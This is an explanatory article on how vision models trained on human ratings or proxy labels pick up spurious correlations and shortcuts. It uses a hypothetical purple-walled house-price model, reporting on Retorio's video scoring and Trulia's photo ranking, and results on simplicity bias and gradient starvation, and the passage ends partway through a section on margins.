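# Spurious correlations in vision models trained on human ratings

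## What does it mean for a house-price model to rely on purple walls?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between the right answer and a feature of the input that the model's builders do not want it to use. Models that score photographs are especially exposed to spurious correlations because a photograph shows much more than what the model is meant to judge. The builders of a model that estimates house prices from listing photographs want it to respond to the size of the rooms and the condition of the kitchen, but the photographs also show wall paint, furniture, weather and parked cars. Any of these may happen to correlate with high prices in the training data.

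A hypothetical house-price model raises its estimate when the photographs show purple walls. Suppose its training sales come from one city, where a developer refurbished several hundred flats in an expensive district and painted one wall purple in each. Purple walls then correlate with high prices in the sale records, although buyers were paying for the district and the new kitchens. If the model learns to add £20,000 for purple walls, it will look accurate on other sales from the same city but overvalue a run-down flat whose owner likes purple.

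### How the model gets its weights

The simplest pricing model uses no images at all. Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, starts from a record of past sales. The sale price is the label, meaning the answer attached to each training example, and the measurable attributes of the house are its features. With floor area and age as features, the model is

price = w_area × area + w_age × age + b

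where the two w's are weights and b is a constant. The weight w_area is the change in predicted price for one more square metre, with age held fixed. Training searches for the weights that bring the predictions closest to the labels. The usual measure of a miss is the squared difference between the two, so a prediction that is off by 3 units costs nine times as much as one that is off by 1.

Large models are trained in small steps because nobody can solve for their best weights directly. The program draws a small random batch of examples, predicts a price for each and subtracts the label to get the error. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, in proportion to the error and to the value of that weight's feature on those examples, and repeats with a new batch.

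We now add a feature that equals 1 if the walls are purple and 0 otherwise, with its own weight, w_purple. Training on a white-walled house doesn't change w_purple, because the feature is zero. If a purple-walled flat sold for £400,000 and the model predicted £380,000, training raises w_purple a little, along with the other weights. If purple-walled flats keep selling for more than the rest of the formula predicts, w_purple keeps rising, whether or not the paint had any effect on the price.

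An image model goes through the same loop, with photographs as the input and a price, or a rating from 1 to 10, as the label, but nobody lists the features by hand. The model is a deep neural network, which has many layers of weighted sums with simple non-linear steps between them, and it computes its features from the pixels. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs, and a typical system may have hundreds of millions of them. No single weight is labelled "purple", so we have to define reliance by how the model behaves. It relies on purple walls if repainting the walls in the photograph, and changing nothing else, changes the estimate.

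### Shortcuts and the tests they pass

The condition of the kitchen is an *intended feature*, a property of the image that the trainer wants the score to depend on. Wall colour is an *incidental feature*, which correlates with the label in the training data but which the trainer does not want the score to depend on. The link between purple walls and high prices in the sale records is the *spurious correlation*, and it can disappear when circumstances change. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses such a link, here "add £20,000 for purple". The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction between the correlation, which is in the data, and a shortcut, which exists only once a model bases its decisions on the correlation. In principle, a model could train on the developer's flats without learning to use wall colour.

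Trainers usually check a model with a *held-out test*. They might split 10,000 houses at random, train on 8,000 and measure the error on the other 2,000. A model that has only stored the price of each training photograph will do badly on those 2,000, so the test detects memorisation. It does not detect the purple-wall rule, because the random split puts some of the developer's flats in both sets, and the rule works on both.

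Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. At least three rules fit the training images: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would use shape, but nothing in the training data favoured that rule over the others.

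They also retell an anecdote about rats that appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was odd because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint on the walls, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour.

A *distribution shift*, a change between the training data and the data the model is used on, exposes a shortcut. Wong's university lecture notes, *distribution shift*, describe it as the failure of the usual assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. For example, the house-price model might be used in another city, where purple walls have nothing to do with price. Or landlords in the first city might start painting their cheapest rentals purple, and using the old rule would then make predictions less accurate than ignoring wall color.

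Some authors call this problem confounding or dataset bias. Others call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was actually reading the questioner's face. The terminology is still not settled, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses three terms in its title.

### What "spurious" means

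The definitions above depend on what the trainer wants. Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly, for a correlation that is not causal and arises by chance or because a third quantity affects both of the others. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both tidal range and night-time brightness. The two are therefore correlated, but the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense because altering the tide would not brighten the night. Night-time brightness might still predict the tides fairly well, because the relationship is stable.

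Non-causality and unreliability are therefore different defects, and researchers currently call both "spurious". *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) defines the term by the absence of causation. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, also cite the causal definition, but explain that these correlations are called spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift.

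Bell and Wang studied what machine-learning researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. From the 713 papers their search found, they randomly sampled 200, kept the 49 that were relevant, added 16 frequently cited works and coded all 65 by hand. Many of the papers defined the term loosely. Bell and Wang sorted the stated reasons for objecting to a correlation into four groups: it has nothing to do with the task (relevance), it may fail on new data (generalizability), a person doing the same task would not use it (human-likeness), or it may hurt somebody (harmfulness). Their coding can establish that all four usages exist in published papers, but it is weaker evidence of how researchers reason in practice.

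None of these grounds can be applied using the data alone. No model generalises to every conceivable dataset, so somebody has to choose which ones matter. People differ in how they judge, and builders often want a system that does better than people. Even relevance, which sounds the most objective of the four, depends on which labels were chosen. Bell and Wang illustrate this with a photograph of a proud angler holding up a tench, taken from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The thousand permitted labels include "tench" but not "angler", so only the fish counts as relevant, though the photographer might have disagreed.

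### Paint, window frames and an expensive car

Purple paint is a spurious predictor of price in almost every sense. Repainting a flat purple before a sale would not add £20,000 to the price, even if a few buyers care about the colour. Fashions in paint change, and no professional valuer would add money for purple walls. Paint is also cheap, and repainting takes only a weekend, so a seller who wants a better score can have purple walls without the quality that used to go with them. The correlation is unlikely to last once people have a reason to do this.

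Window frames are harder to classify. New frames keep heat in and are expensive to install, so buyers plausibly pay more for a house that has them, and that part of the correlation with price is causal. Another part exists because new frames are evidence of things that photographs don't show. An owner who has replaced the windows has quite possibly replaced the boiler and wiring too.

A distinction that Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, draw for text is helpful here. Punctuation in a review is irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the product, and a model should ignore it. A negation word such as "not" is different: its effect depends on the words around it, and even an ideal reader has to use it, though never on its own. Window frames are closer to "not" than to a comma. New frames beside a sound roof suggest a thorough renovation, while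 the same frames set in damp walls suggest an owner preparing to sell. A model that takes frames into account is doing nothing wrong, but one that adds a fixed sum for them whatever else is in the picture has a shortcut. (The parallel is loose, since a valuer could manage without looking at the frames and a reader cannot manage without "not".)

The expensive car outside the house may be spurious in one sense but not in another. Removing the car would not change the house, so the car does not affect the price. Lindenthal (2021), in slides on automated valuation models (programs that estimate a property's market value), asks whether wealth drives both car brands and home values. If it does, the correlation could be very stable, since rich people buy expensive cars and expensive houses in many cities. A researcher who cares only about generalisation might then keep the car as a predictor, while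 a statistician would call the link spurious. A human valuer might also be swayed by the car without admitting it.

The objection from harm is stronger. A model that infers wealth from the driveway will value the same house lower when a poorer family lives in it, and a bank that relies on the model's valuation will lend that family less. Lindenthal's slides also mention possible externalities, which are effects on people outside a transaction. This may mean that buyers pay more to have prosperous neighbours. If so, cars along the street provide some information about something buyers value, even though the cars aren't part of any house.

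### Incidental to what?

Studying the photographs more carefully would not settle the case of the car, because a person has to decide which features are relevant to the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formally defines a correlation as spurious when it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The survey's example is a model that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The lake in the background is spurious if the aim is to sort the birds by their own characteristics, but relevant if the aim is to sort them by habitat, in which case the bird's shape becomes the spurious feature.

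This definition does not depend on the strength of the correlation. On this point the survey disagrees with Ye and colleagues, whose formal definition requires that the attribute be non-predictive of the label and occur with more than one label. The survey is right. If every purple-walled flat in the records had sold for a high price, the correlation would fall outside the narrower definition, yet the model would be at greater risk of relying on wall colour, because the data would contain no cheap purple-walled flat to counter the correlation.

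A feature is incidental only relative to a purpose, and "score this house" does not state one. The trainer might want to predict the rating people would give after looking at the photographs, the price buyers would pay, or what the house is worth to its occupants, which depends on warmth, quiet, light and how often the roof leaks. Ratings and sale prices are easy to collect, but nobody records the third. A trainer who cares about it will usually use a *proxy label*, a label that stands in for the quantity of interest because it is easier to obtain.

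Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the model is meant to predict. If raters like purple walls and the aim is to predict their ratings, wall colour is an intended feature and the model should respond to it. Fairness aside, a car in the photo may help a bank that only wants to predict next month's sale price in the same city, but it doesn't help a family judge what the house would be like to live in.

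An old single-glazed sash window can even raise a house's rating and price while making the house worse to live in. Raters may like how it looks and buyers may pay extra for period character, but the people who move in get the draughts and the heating bill. A model trained on ratings would misjudge the window if it were used to advise those people, even though it would be predicting its label correctly and taking no shortcut. Collecting more ratings would not fix the error, because the new raters would like the window too.

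## How do incidental features get into data that people have rated?

Suppose a trainer has 10,000 listing photographs with ratings from 1 to 10, and the houses with purple walls have higher ratings. The raters may like purple and add a point when they see it. Or they may not care about paint, but the trainer took most of the good houses from the brochures of a developer who favours purple. Or the trainer may have used asking prices instead of hiring raters, and sellers in expensive districts happen to like purple. The correlation looks much the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Telling raters to ignore the paint may help if they like purple, but it won't fix a lopsided collection of photographs.

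### Raters who react to the feature

Software that scores job applicants from video is a well-known example. In 2021, journalists at Bavaria's public broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk, tested a Munich start-up's product that scores applicants' personalities from interview videos, rating their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), the broadcaster's guide to its methods, does not name the start-up, but Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* identifies it as Retorio.

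The journalists made several hundred clips and changed one factor at a time. In one set, an actress answered the interview questions in different outfits, always with the same words and manner. In the other, video producers digitally altered recordings of a varied group of people. Each altered recording is a *counterfactual edit*, a copy with one feature changed and the rest kept. If the score differs between the original and the copy, the changed feature must be responsible. (The actress is a slightly weaker test, since nobody repeats a performance exactly.)

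According to Inverse, glasses lowered the actress's conscientiousness score, and a headscarf made her neuroticism score much lower. An Asian man scored higher on conscientiousness and lower on neuroticism with a bookshelf or art behind him than with a plain background. Darkening the video of a Black woman lowered her agreeableness score and raised her neuroticism score. Changes to the sound had little effect. Neither account gives the size of these shifts, and each reported result concerns one person. The test therefore establishes that the software responded to backgrounds and accessories, but not how much a typical applicant would gain from a bookshelf.

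The labels are a plausible explanation. In an undated description of its model, Retorio reports that more than 2,500 people from five continents watched short video clips and rated the personality of the person in each. The dataset covers over 12,000 people, with several ratings for each video. The raters could see any bookshelf in a clip. If they took it as a sign of diligence, they rated the person slightly higher, and a model that predicts their ratings well has to do the same.

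Retorio replied to the journalists that such factors also count in a normal job interview. This is a fair description of what the model predicts, because the label is a stranger's impression, and strangers notice bookshelves. Researchers openly call this "apparent" personality. Masumura, Orihashi and colleagues, in *Multimodal Fine-Grained Apparent Personality Trait Recognition*, note that earlier work usually took the scores given by many other people as the correct answer. But the start-up's developers claimed to customers that the software built a behavioural profile from voice, language, gestures and facial expressions, a list that does not include background objects such as bookshelves.

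An employer presumably wants to know how well someone will do the job, and an impression is only a proxy for that. Retorio defends using impressions by citing research in which other people's ratings predicted job performance better than applicants' ratings of themselves, but the raters it mentions were supervisors, co-workers and customers who had dealt with the person at work. It also cites studies closer to its own procedure, in which ratings based on 30-second clips had some predictive value. But ratings that are accurate on average can still be raised by irrelevant details such as visible furniture.

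Retorio's accuracy figure can't show whether a bookshelf in the background raises a person's score. The company claims 90% accuracy, meaning that its estimates differ on average by 10% from the rating a group of people would have given, so a 3 might come out as 2.7 or 3.3. A model that copied the observers' liking for bookshelves would score better on this measure than one that ignored them. Retorio looked for bias in the ratings by comparing averages between groups, such as the extraversion of white and Black people, and adjusted them where it attributed the difference to group membership. It then ran the finished model on a public collection of face pictures and found very similar averages across ethnicities, ages and sexes. Both steps cover only demographic groups that somebody thought to compare, and two groups can have identical averages even if a bookshelf raises the score of every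 member of both.

The journalists tested only the model, so none of this proves that the observers were the source. Perhaps the people with bookshelves in the training videos really did speak and sit in ways that seemed more organised, and the model used the shelves as an easy way to recognise them. To tell the two explanations apart, somebody would have to show the edited clips to new observers and see whether their ratings also rise.

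The same uncertainty affects another of Bayerischer Rundfunk's experiments, on four commercial systems that score how sexually suggestive an image is. A male reporter stood bare-chested in front of the camera, and two of the systems gave him a low score. He then put on a black bra, which covered more of him, and both systems scored the video as very suggestive. The broadcaster concludes that the systems had learned from their training examples to score anybody in a bra this way. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't show whether raters had marked bras as suggestive in themselves or whether most of the bras in the training images appeared in erotic photographs.

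### Smiles and friendly bars

Few datasets contain both people's impressions from photographs and a better measurement of the same thing. *Like Partying?* (Redi, Quercia and colleagues, 2015) used one that does, covering 24 bars and 25 cafés in Austin, Texas. Ten people guessed what each venue was like from 25 profile pictures of its visitors, without going there. Ten others visited the venues and rated them there. Both groups used 72 scales, such as "creepy" or "open-minded", which the researchers reduced to 18.

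The people who saw only the pictures seem to have taken smiles as a sign of a friendly place. The correlation between smiling faces and guessed friendliness was 0.57, where 1 would mean that both ranked the venues identically and 0 that they were unrelated. Guessed friendliness had almost no correlation with the friendliness that visitors reported (−0.02). So a model trained on the guesses would learn to associate smiles with friendliness and would pass a held-out test labeled by the same guessers, but it would not help anyone choose a friendly bar.

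Redi and colleagues instead trained their algorithm on the on-the-spot ratings. Its predictions of friendliness reached a correlation of 0.42 and relied on different features, chiefly sunglasses. For "social" venues, the guessers appear to have gone by race and reached 0.15, while the algorithm reached 0.30 using the brightness of the pictures and the amount of white in them. The guessers did better than the algorithm on places for reading (0.78 against 0.59) and open-minded places (0.50 against 0.18).

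The sunglasses finding may itself be a fluke. The researchers computed 2,322 correlations, between 129 visual features and 18 scales, from only 49 venues. Even if no feature were related to any scale, about 116 of these would pass the usual 5% threshold for significance. The algorithm then used the five features with the strongest correlations. If the researchers chose those five using all 49 venues, the choice was based partly on each venue held back for testing. The correlation of −0.02 is also uncertain, by nearly 0.3 in either direction. The study does support the more modest conclusion that people who judge from pictures rely on cues that sometimes mislead them, and that a model trained on their judgements would learn to rely on the same cues.

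House ratings have the same weakness because raters see the listing, not the house. A vase of flowers in a photo may raise a kitchen's rating, just as a smile raises a bar's.

### Why more raters don't remove a shared bias

An obvious response is to ask more people. We can write one person's rating of a house as

rating = quality + shared bias + individual error

where the shared bias is, say, one extra point for purple walls, and the individual error differs from rater to rater and is zero on average. If the raters work independently, the error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number. Suppose a single rater is typically off by 2 points. The average of 4 raters is then typically off by 1 point, the average of 25 by 0.4 and the average of 100 by 0.2. The extra point for purple is in every one of those ratings, so it is also in their average, however many people take part.

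A bias can remain in averaged ratings even if only some raters share it. If half the raters add two points for purple and the others ignore it, the average bonus is one point. If half add a point and half subtract one, the reactions cancel. The bias left in the data is the average reaction among the kind of people who do the rating. Recruiting a different kind of rater may change that average, whereas recruiting more of the same kind will only measure it more precisely.

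Agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Henss (2024), in *Social Perception of Male Faces*, had 1,618 people each rate one randomly chosen portrait out of 59 on 36 personality scales, or about 27 raters per portrait. The ratings mostly had high to very high reliability, so another 27 strangers would probably have given a portrait similar averages, but they might all have been wrong about the man. Henss also recorded whether the men wore glasses, one of the features that changed Retorio's scores.

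Training a model also averages ratings. When a thousand purple-walled houses have one rating each, the individual errors largely cancel, and the model can learn the extra points raters give for purple even though no house had a second rater. Trainers can therefore tolerate a good deal of random error if they have enough photographs, but they have much less protection against an error that all the raters make in the same direction.

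### Instructions that try to block a cue

The easiest protection is to tell raters what to ignore. An unsigned guide for people scoring houses from listing photographs includes the instruction "Don't be misled by staging furniture!", meaning furniture that a seller brings in for the photographs and removes after the sale. Under the guide, raters score each house from 1 to 10 based on things that are hard to change, such as ceiling heights, windows, light and the quality of the kitchen. They are also supposed to disregard bad photography and be as likely to give a 9 to a three-bedroom house as to one with eight bedrooms. The guide doesn't name a project or state the purpose of the ratings, but its references to common areas and a "community-friendly" layout suggest that somebody was looking for a house to share.

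These instructions separate intended features from incidental ones quite well, but the guide's descriptions of each score mix the two. A house that deserves a 1 has, among other faults, "ugly paint / tiling" and dim lighting. Paint is one of the easiest things in a house to change, and dim lighting may be the photographer's fault. Raters may also award bonus points for "personality". One rater might add a point for purple walls because they show personality, while another might take one off because they are ugly. Both would be following the guide, and wall colour would affect the labels they produce.

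The pace makes it hard to follow the guide's warning to discount furniture. The target is one rating every ten seconds, which would leave half a second per photograph for a listing with 20. Raters are meant to learn the guide in the first ten minutes, or about 60 houses, and then stop consulting it and go with their gut. But to discount a sofa, a rater has to notice that it is staging, imagine the room without it and judge what is left. The gut reaction comes before these deliberate steps, so it is a response to the room with the sofa in it.

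At ten seconds each, raters produce 360 ratings an hour, against 60 at a minute each. The guide accepts that a rating may be off by a couple of points, and if those errors are random, having six times as many ratings more than makes up for them. Quick impressions can also be accurate. Retorio cites research in which people judged extraversion correctly after seeing a face for 50 milliseconds. But sellers stage houses to improve the quick impression, so the errors that staging causes will nearly all make the ratings too high. The guide contains no check on whether raters ignored the furniture. A trainer could check this by slipping in some houses twice, once furnished and once empty, and comparing the scores.

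A surer method is to remove the cue before anybody rates the image, so that it can't influence even raters who work quickly. In *Deconstructing Taste*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a car wheel look sporty or luxurious, and worried that raters would respond to the brand. They took 1,000 product photographs, erased the logos at the centre of the wheels, blurred the places where other branding might appear, and converted the images to greyscale, partly because sports cars often have brightly coloured brake parts. Raters then compared pairs drawn from 80 of these images.

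The method only works for cues that researchers think of and can remove without damaging the rest of the image. Turning an image of a kitchen grey would hide the purple walls, but also the difference between oak and plastic, and erasing a sofa means inventing the floor underneath it. When cues are left in, researchers can't identify them from the ratings because, as Hong and colleagues point out, a rating of a whole image doesn't record which parts of it drove the judgement. The same is true of the comparisons used to train preference models, which predict which of several generated images people would choose.

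A model can also learn to rely on an incidental feature that had no effect on the ratings. Suppose raters judge grey pictures of wheels, so they cannot see colour, and the trainer then attaches their scores to the original colour photographs. If sporty wheels tend to come with red brakes, the model can learn to associate red with sportiness.

### Photographs that come from different places

Red brakes would then be in the data because of how the images were collected, even if no rater responded to them. Paul Cantrell, who teaches computer science at Macalester College, tells a story about this in a social-media thread. Some years earlier, he had helped a student prepare a talk on a team project. Her team wanted to know whether a program could tell pleasant rooms from depressing ones by their colours alone. They photographed rooms on campus, tagged each photograph by hand as positive or negative,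 extracted the colour palettes and trained a model on them.

The model's answers matched the tags, but it had learned to recognise photographs by the college's admissions department. The team had used mostly publicity photographs for the happy rooms, and these had more vivid colours because the department had prepared them for recruiting material. Depressing rooms rarely appear in brochures, so the team had photographed most of those themselves. Cantrell tells this anecdote from memory, without figures, and does not explain how the team found the problem. It is still a useful example because every step seems sensible and the tags may all have been correct.

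The model could have classified most of the photographs correctly with very little information about the rooms themselves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 45 of 50 happy rooms appeared in publicity photographs and 45 of 50 sad rooms appeared in the students' own pictures. The rule "vivid means happy" would be right for 90 of the 100 rooms, and about 90% of the time on a held-out test drawn from the same collection of photographs. If the students had photographed all 100 rooms with their own camera, the rule would have done no better than chance.

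More raters would not have helped the students either. A hundred people could have agreed that the sunny library was pleasant and the basement corridor was not, and the library would still have had the brighter photograph. The team needed different photographs, ideally with some rooms photographed in both styles. In Cantrell's story, though, the vividness may not have been purely incidental. The students were judging rooms partly from pictures, and a vivid picture may have made a room seem nicer, in which case the tags partly reflected vividness too.

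Collections of house photographs are prone to the same problem. Agents are more likely to hire a photographer for an expensive house, so sharpness, wide-angle lenses and blue skies may correlate with high prices. The refurbished flats with purple walls are a similar case, because nobody had judged the paint.

Leaving houses out can also distort a collection. The guide for house raters lets them skip listings that have no pictures of the interior. This saves time, but some sellers omit those pictures because the interior is bad. A plain exterior may then go with a decent interior more often among the rated houses than among all listings, because raters skipped many of the houses with a plain exterior and a terrible interior.

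### When the label is about something else

Rating thousands of photographs is slow, and a company may already have another label that seems close enough. Trulia's *What Makes a Photo Click* describes such a case. The American property website wanted to show the most appealing photograph of each listing first. Part of its solution was an image-quality model meant to give high scores to sharp, professional pictures of staged rooms with features such as chandeliers and fireplaces, and low scores to blurred or cluttered ones.

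Trulia did not have enough photographs labelled for quality, but it had a model that sorted properties into "Luxury" and "Fixer" (a house in need of repair) by price, keywords in their descriptions and similar information. The staff noticed that luxury homes often had professional photographs and fixers usually had poor ones. They therefore used the type of home as a proxy label for photo quality, and trained the image-quality model to tell photographs of luxury homes from photographs of fixers.

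Each photograph gets its label from the property it shows, so a blurred snapshot of a mansion's laundry room is labeled good and a beautifully lit photograph of a damp cottage is labeled bad. Rare, random errors of this kind would matter little, because they cancel over many photographs. Systematic differences between the two sets matter more. Price depends heavily on location, so photographs of luxury homes will show more sea views, bigger gardens, and the plants and building styles typical of rich districts. They will also show larger rooms, newer furniture and different window frames. Photographs of fixers probably show more bare rooms, because the owner has died or moved out. All of these differences help the model tell the two sets apart, as purple paint would if it were popular in expensive districts, but few of them have anything to do with photography.

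Sea views go with high prices across the whole market, and they are incidental only because Trulia was using price to learn about photographs. Even a perfectly representative collection of listings would not have prevented this problem. Careless raters did not cause it either, because nobody rated the photographs.

Trulia tested the complete system on its rental site against the old practice of showing each listing's first photograph. It reports significant improvements in how often people engaged with listings and got in touch, but gives no figures. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the image-quality model, because the system also used a model that detected unsuitable content, such as watermarks, and another that identified the type of room. Users might also respond more to a sea view or a chandelier than to sharp focus, and Trulia had good commercial reasons to show photographs with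 such features.

Trulia's use of the scores also made the proxy safer than it looks. The system compared photographs only within a single listing, where they all share the same price and district. A bonus for rich districts would raise the score of every photograph and mostly leave their order unchanged. The scores would be far less safe for ranking different homes, because a well-kept flat in a poor district would rank below a neglected one near the sea.

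## Why does training pick up the incidental feature?

Using wall colour can be the most accurate way to predict ratings, even if the raters ignore paint. Suppose every house has a true quality q, with mean 0 and variance 1, and raters judge it perfectly, so the rating equals q. The model can't observe q, but it gets two cues from the photographs:

c = q + noise of variance 1

s = q + noise of variance 0.25

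The intended cue c is the visible condition of the kitchen, and the incidental cue s is the amount of purple on the walls. The noise in each cue averages zero and is independent of q and of the noise in the other cue. The kitchen is the noisier cue because photographs leave out much of what makes a house good. Purple is more accurate only because of where the photographs came from. Perhaps the developer used more purple paint in its better flats.

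The model predicts w_c × c + w_s × s. Its error consists of the part of q that the weights miss and the noise that comes in with each cue, so the mean squared error is

(1 − w_c − w_s)² + w_c² + 0.25 w_s²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero. This gives w_c = 1 − w_c − w_s and 0.25 w_s = 1 − w_c − w_s, so w_s is four times w_c. The solution is w_c = 1/6 and w_s = 2/3.

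| Model | Error on houses from the same source | Error once purple is unrelated to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kitchen only (weight 1/2) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Purple only (weight 4/5) | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Both (weights 1/6 and 2/3) | 0.17 | 1.28 |

In the last column, the amount of purple varies as much as before but is no longer related to q. The model that uses both cues now does worse than one that predicts the average for every photograph.

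Using purple is correct under the training objective. A trainer who compared the models on a held-out test would choose the one that uses both cues, because its error is a third of the kitchen-only model's. More ratings from the same source would not help either, since 1/6 and 2/3 are the best weights even with unlimited data. With these weights, a seller gains more from paint than from a better kitchen. Purple would still get some weight if it were the worse cue. If its noise had variance 4, its weight would be 1/9, because it would still add some information that the kitchen cue lacks.

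*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires a spurious feature to carry information about the target that the core feature lacks in the training data, but no such information in deployment. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* similarly proves that, in regression with many features, relying on the spurious feature can lower test error as long as the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. The analysis extends to some non-linear models with more parameters than training examples.

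The two-cue argument works only if the intended cue is incomplete. If we remove the noise from c, the best weights are 1 on the kitchen and 0 on purple, so using wall colour does not improve the training objective. But Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that classifiers also rely on backgrounds when the shape of the object fully determines the label. Something about training itself must favour the incidental feature in those cases.

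### Simplicity bias

One possible explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested how strong this bias is in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using images made of two pictures stacked vertically. The top picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom was a photograph of a car or a truck. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so a network could use either half to classify the image.

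Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy after training on 50,000 of these images. Shah and colleagues then shuffled either the photographs or the digits among the test images. Shuffling the photographs left the outputs essentially unchanged, while shuffling the digits left the networks unable to tell the classes apart. The networks had relied only on the digits, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

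Digits were a slightly better predictor than photographs in this test, so a preference for digits is not very surprising. A test on artificial data gives stronger evidence. The researchers counted a feature as simpler if the boundary between the classes needed fewer straight pieces. The simple feature needed only one cut, with high values in one class and low values in the other. For each complex feature, the two classes alternated in seven bands. The simple feature gave the right answer for at most 95% of examples, and each complex feature for 100%.

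The networks relied only on the simple feature and got about 95% of test examples right. Networks of the same sizes reached 100% when the researchers removed that feature from the data. In the two-cue example, using purple made the model more accurate on similar houses, but here relying on the simple feature lowered accuracy even on data from the same source as the training data. An extensive search over training settings didn't fix the problem.

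The evidence comes from constructed datasets, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect is as extreme elsewhere. Their measure of simplicity is also hard to apply to photographs. Nobody has counted how many cuts a network needs to detect wall colour or to judge a kitchen, although wall colour looks simpler because a network could get it by averaging pixel values, while judging a kitchen means recognising worktops, damage and wear. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, criticised the earlier work for lacking a general definition of a feature. They supplied one and rigorously established the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer, which are much shallower than the ones that score photographs.

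### When the error gets small, learning slows down

Simplicity bias describes which rule a model ends up using, but not how training leads to it. Part of the explanation is that a model learns from its errors, so it learns little from an example it already gets right.

Suppose a classifier sorts houses into good and bad and outputs a probability for each label. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, each example changes the model's scores in proportion to how far the correct label's probability falls short of 1. That gap is 0.5 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 99%. If purple walls alone bring the probability from 50% to 99%, those houses then contribute a fiftieth as much to learning about kitchens.

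Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. In their analysis, frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first weakens the trained model's response to the second. They proved, for a simplified network with two classes and two features, that this happens under cross-entropy when the features are of unequal strength and linked in the data.

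They also showed the same effect with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the points slightly to leave a narrow gap, so that the horizontal coordinate alone was enough to separate the classes. The network now ignored the vertical coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training and several standard changes to the method did not restore the curved boundary.

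Their best-known test is less convincing as evidence of starvation. The model had to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), and each digit had a colour that usually agreed with its label in training and usually disagreed in the test. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. But the researchers had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the shape of the digit could predict at most 75% of them. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other. Colour was therefore the better predictor, as purple was in the two-cue example, and relying on it would make sense even without starvation.

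Celebrity portraits provide a fairer test because the label was hair colour, visible in the picture. Only 0.85% of the 162,000 training photographs showed blond men. An ordinary network classified 94.6% of test photographs correctly on average, but only 40.4% in the worst group, blond men. Changing the loss function raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2%, so the photographs contained enough information for the network to do much better.

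A model that predicts ratings from 1 to 10 usually trains on squared error, which the starvation theorem does not cover, but a related effect can still occur. Suppose wall colour and kitchen condition both predict the rating perfectly, but the colour signal is three times as large. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so the colour weight grows three times as fast. Its contribution to the prediction, which is the weight times the feature, grows nine times as fast. If both weights start at zero, colour therefore supplies 90% of the prediction by the time the error reaches zero and the weights stop changing.

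If purple were a slightly worse predictor than the kitchen, further training of a linear model would eventually correct the weights, but for classifiers this can take an extremely long time. Nagarajan and colleagues analysed a task in which the intended feature always equals the label (+1 or −1) and the incidental feature equals it with probability p. On the first step, the intended feature's weight gets an average push of 1, and the incidental feature's weight gets p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. When p is 95%, the incidental feature's weight gets an average push of 0.9, even though the classifier doesn't need that feature.

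The classifier would stop using the incidental feature if training went on forever. But the updates shrink as the error falls, and the feature's share of the output decreases only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving that share requires roughly squaring the time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. Nagarajan and colleagues call the cause of this delay a statistical skew. To isolate it in neural networks, they built a dataset in which the incidental feature agreed with the label exactly half the time, then copied the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no information about the task, but networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the incidental feature, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs of objects.

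### A rule with few exceptions

Even unlimited training would not always remove the incidental feature. Many settings of the weights can classify every training example correctly. Among these, a linear classifier trained for long enough with cross-entropy approaches the smallest weights that keep every example a fixed distance, or margin, from the wrong side of the boundary.

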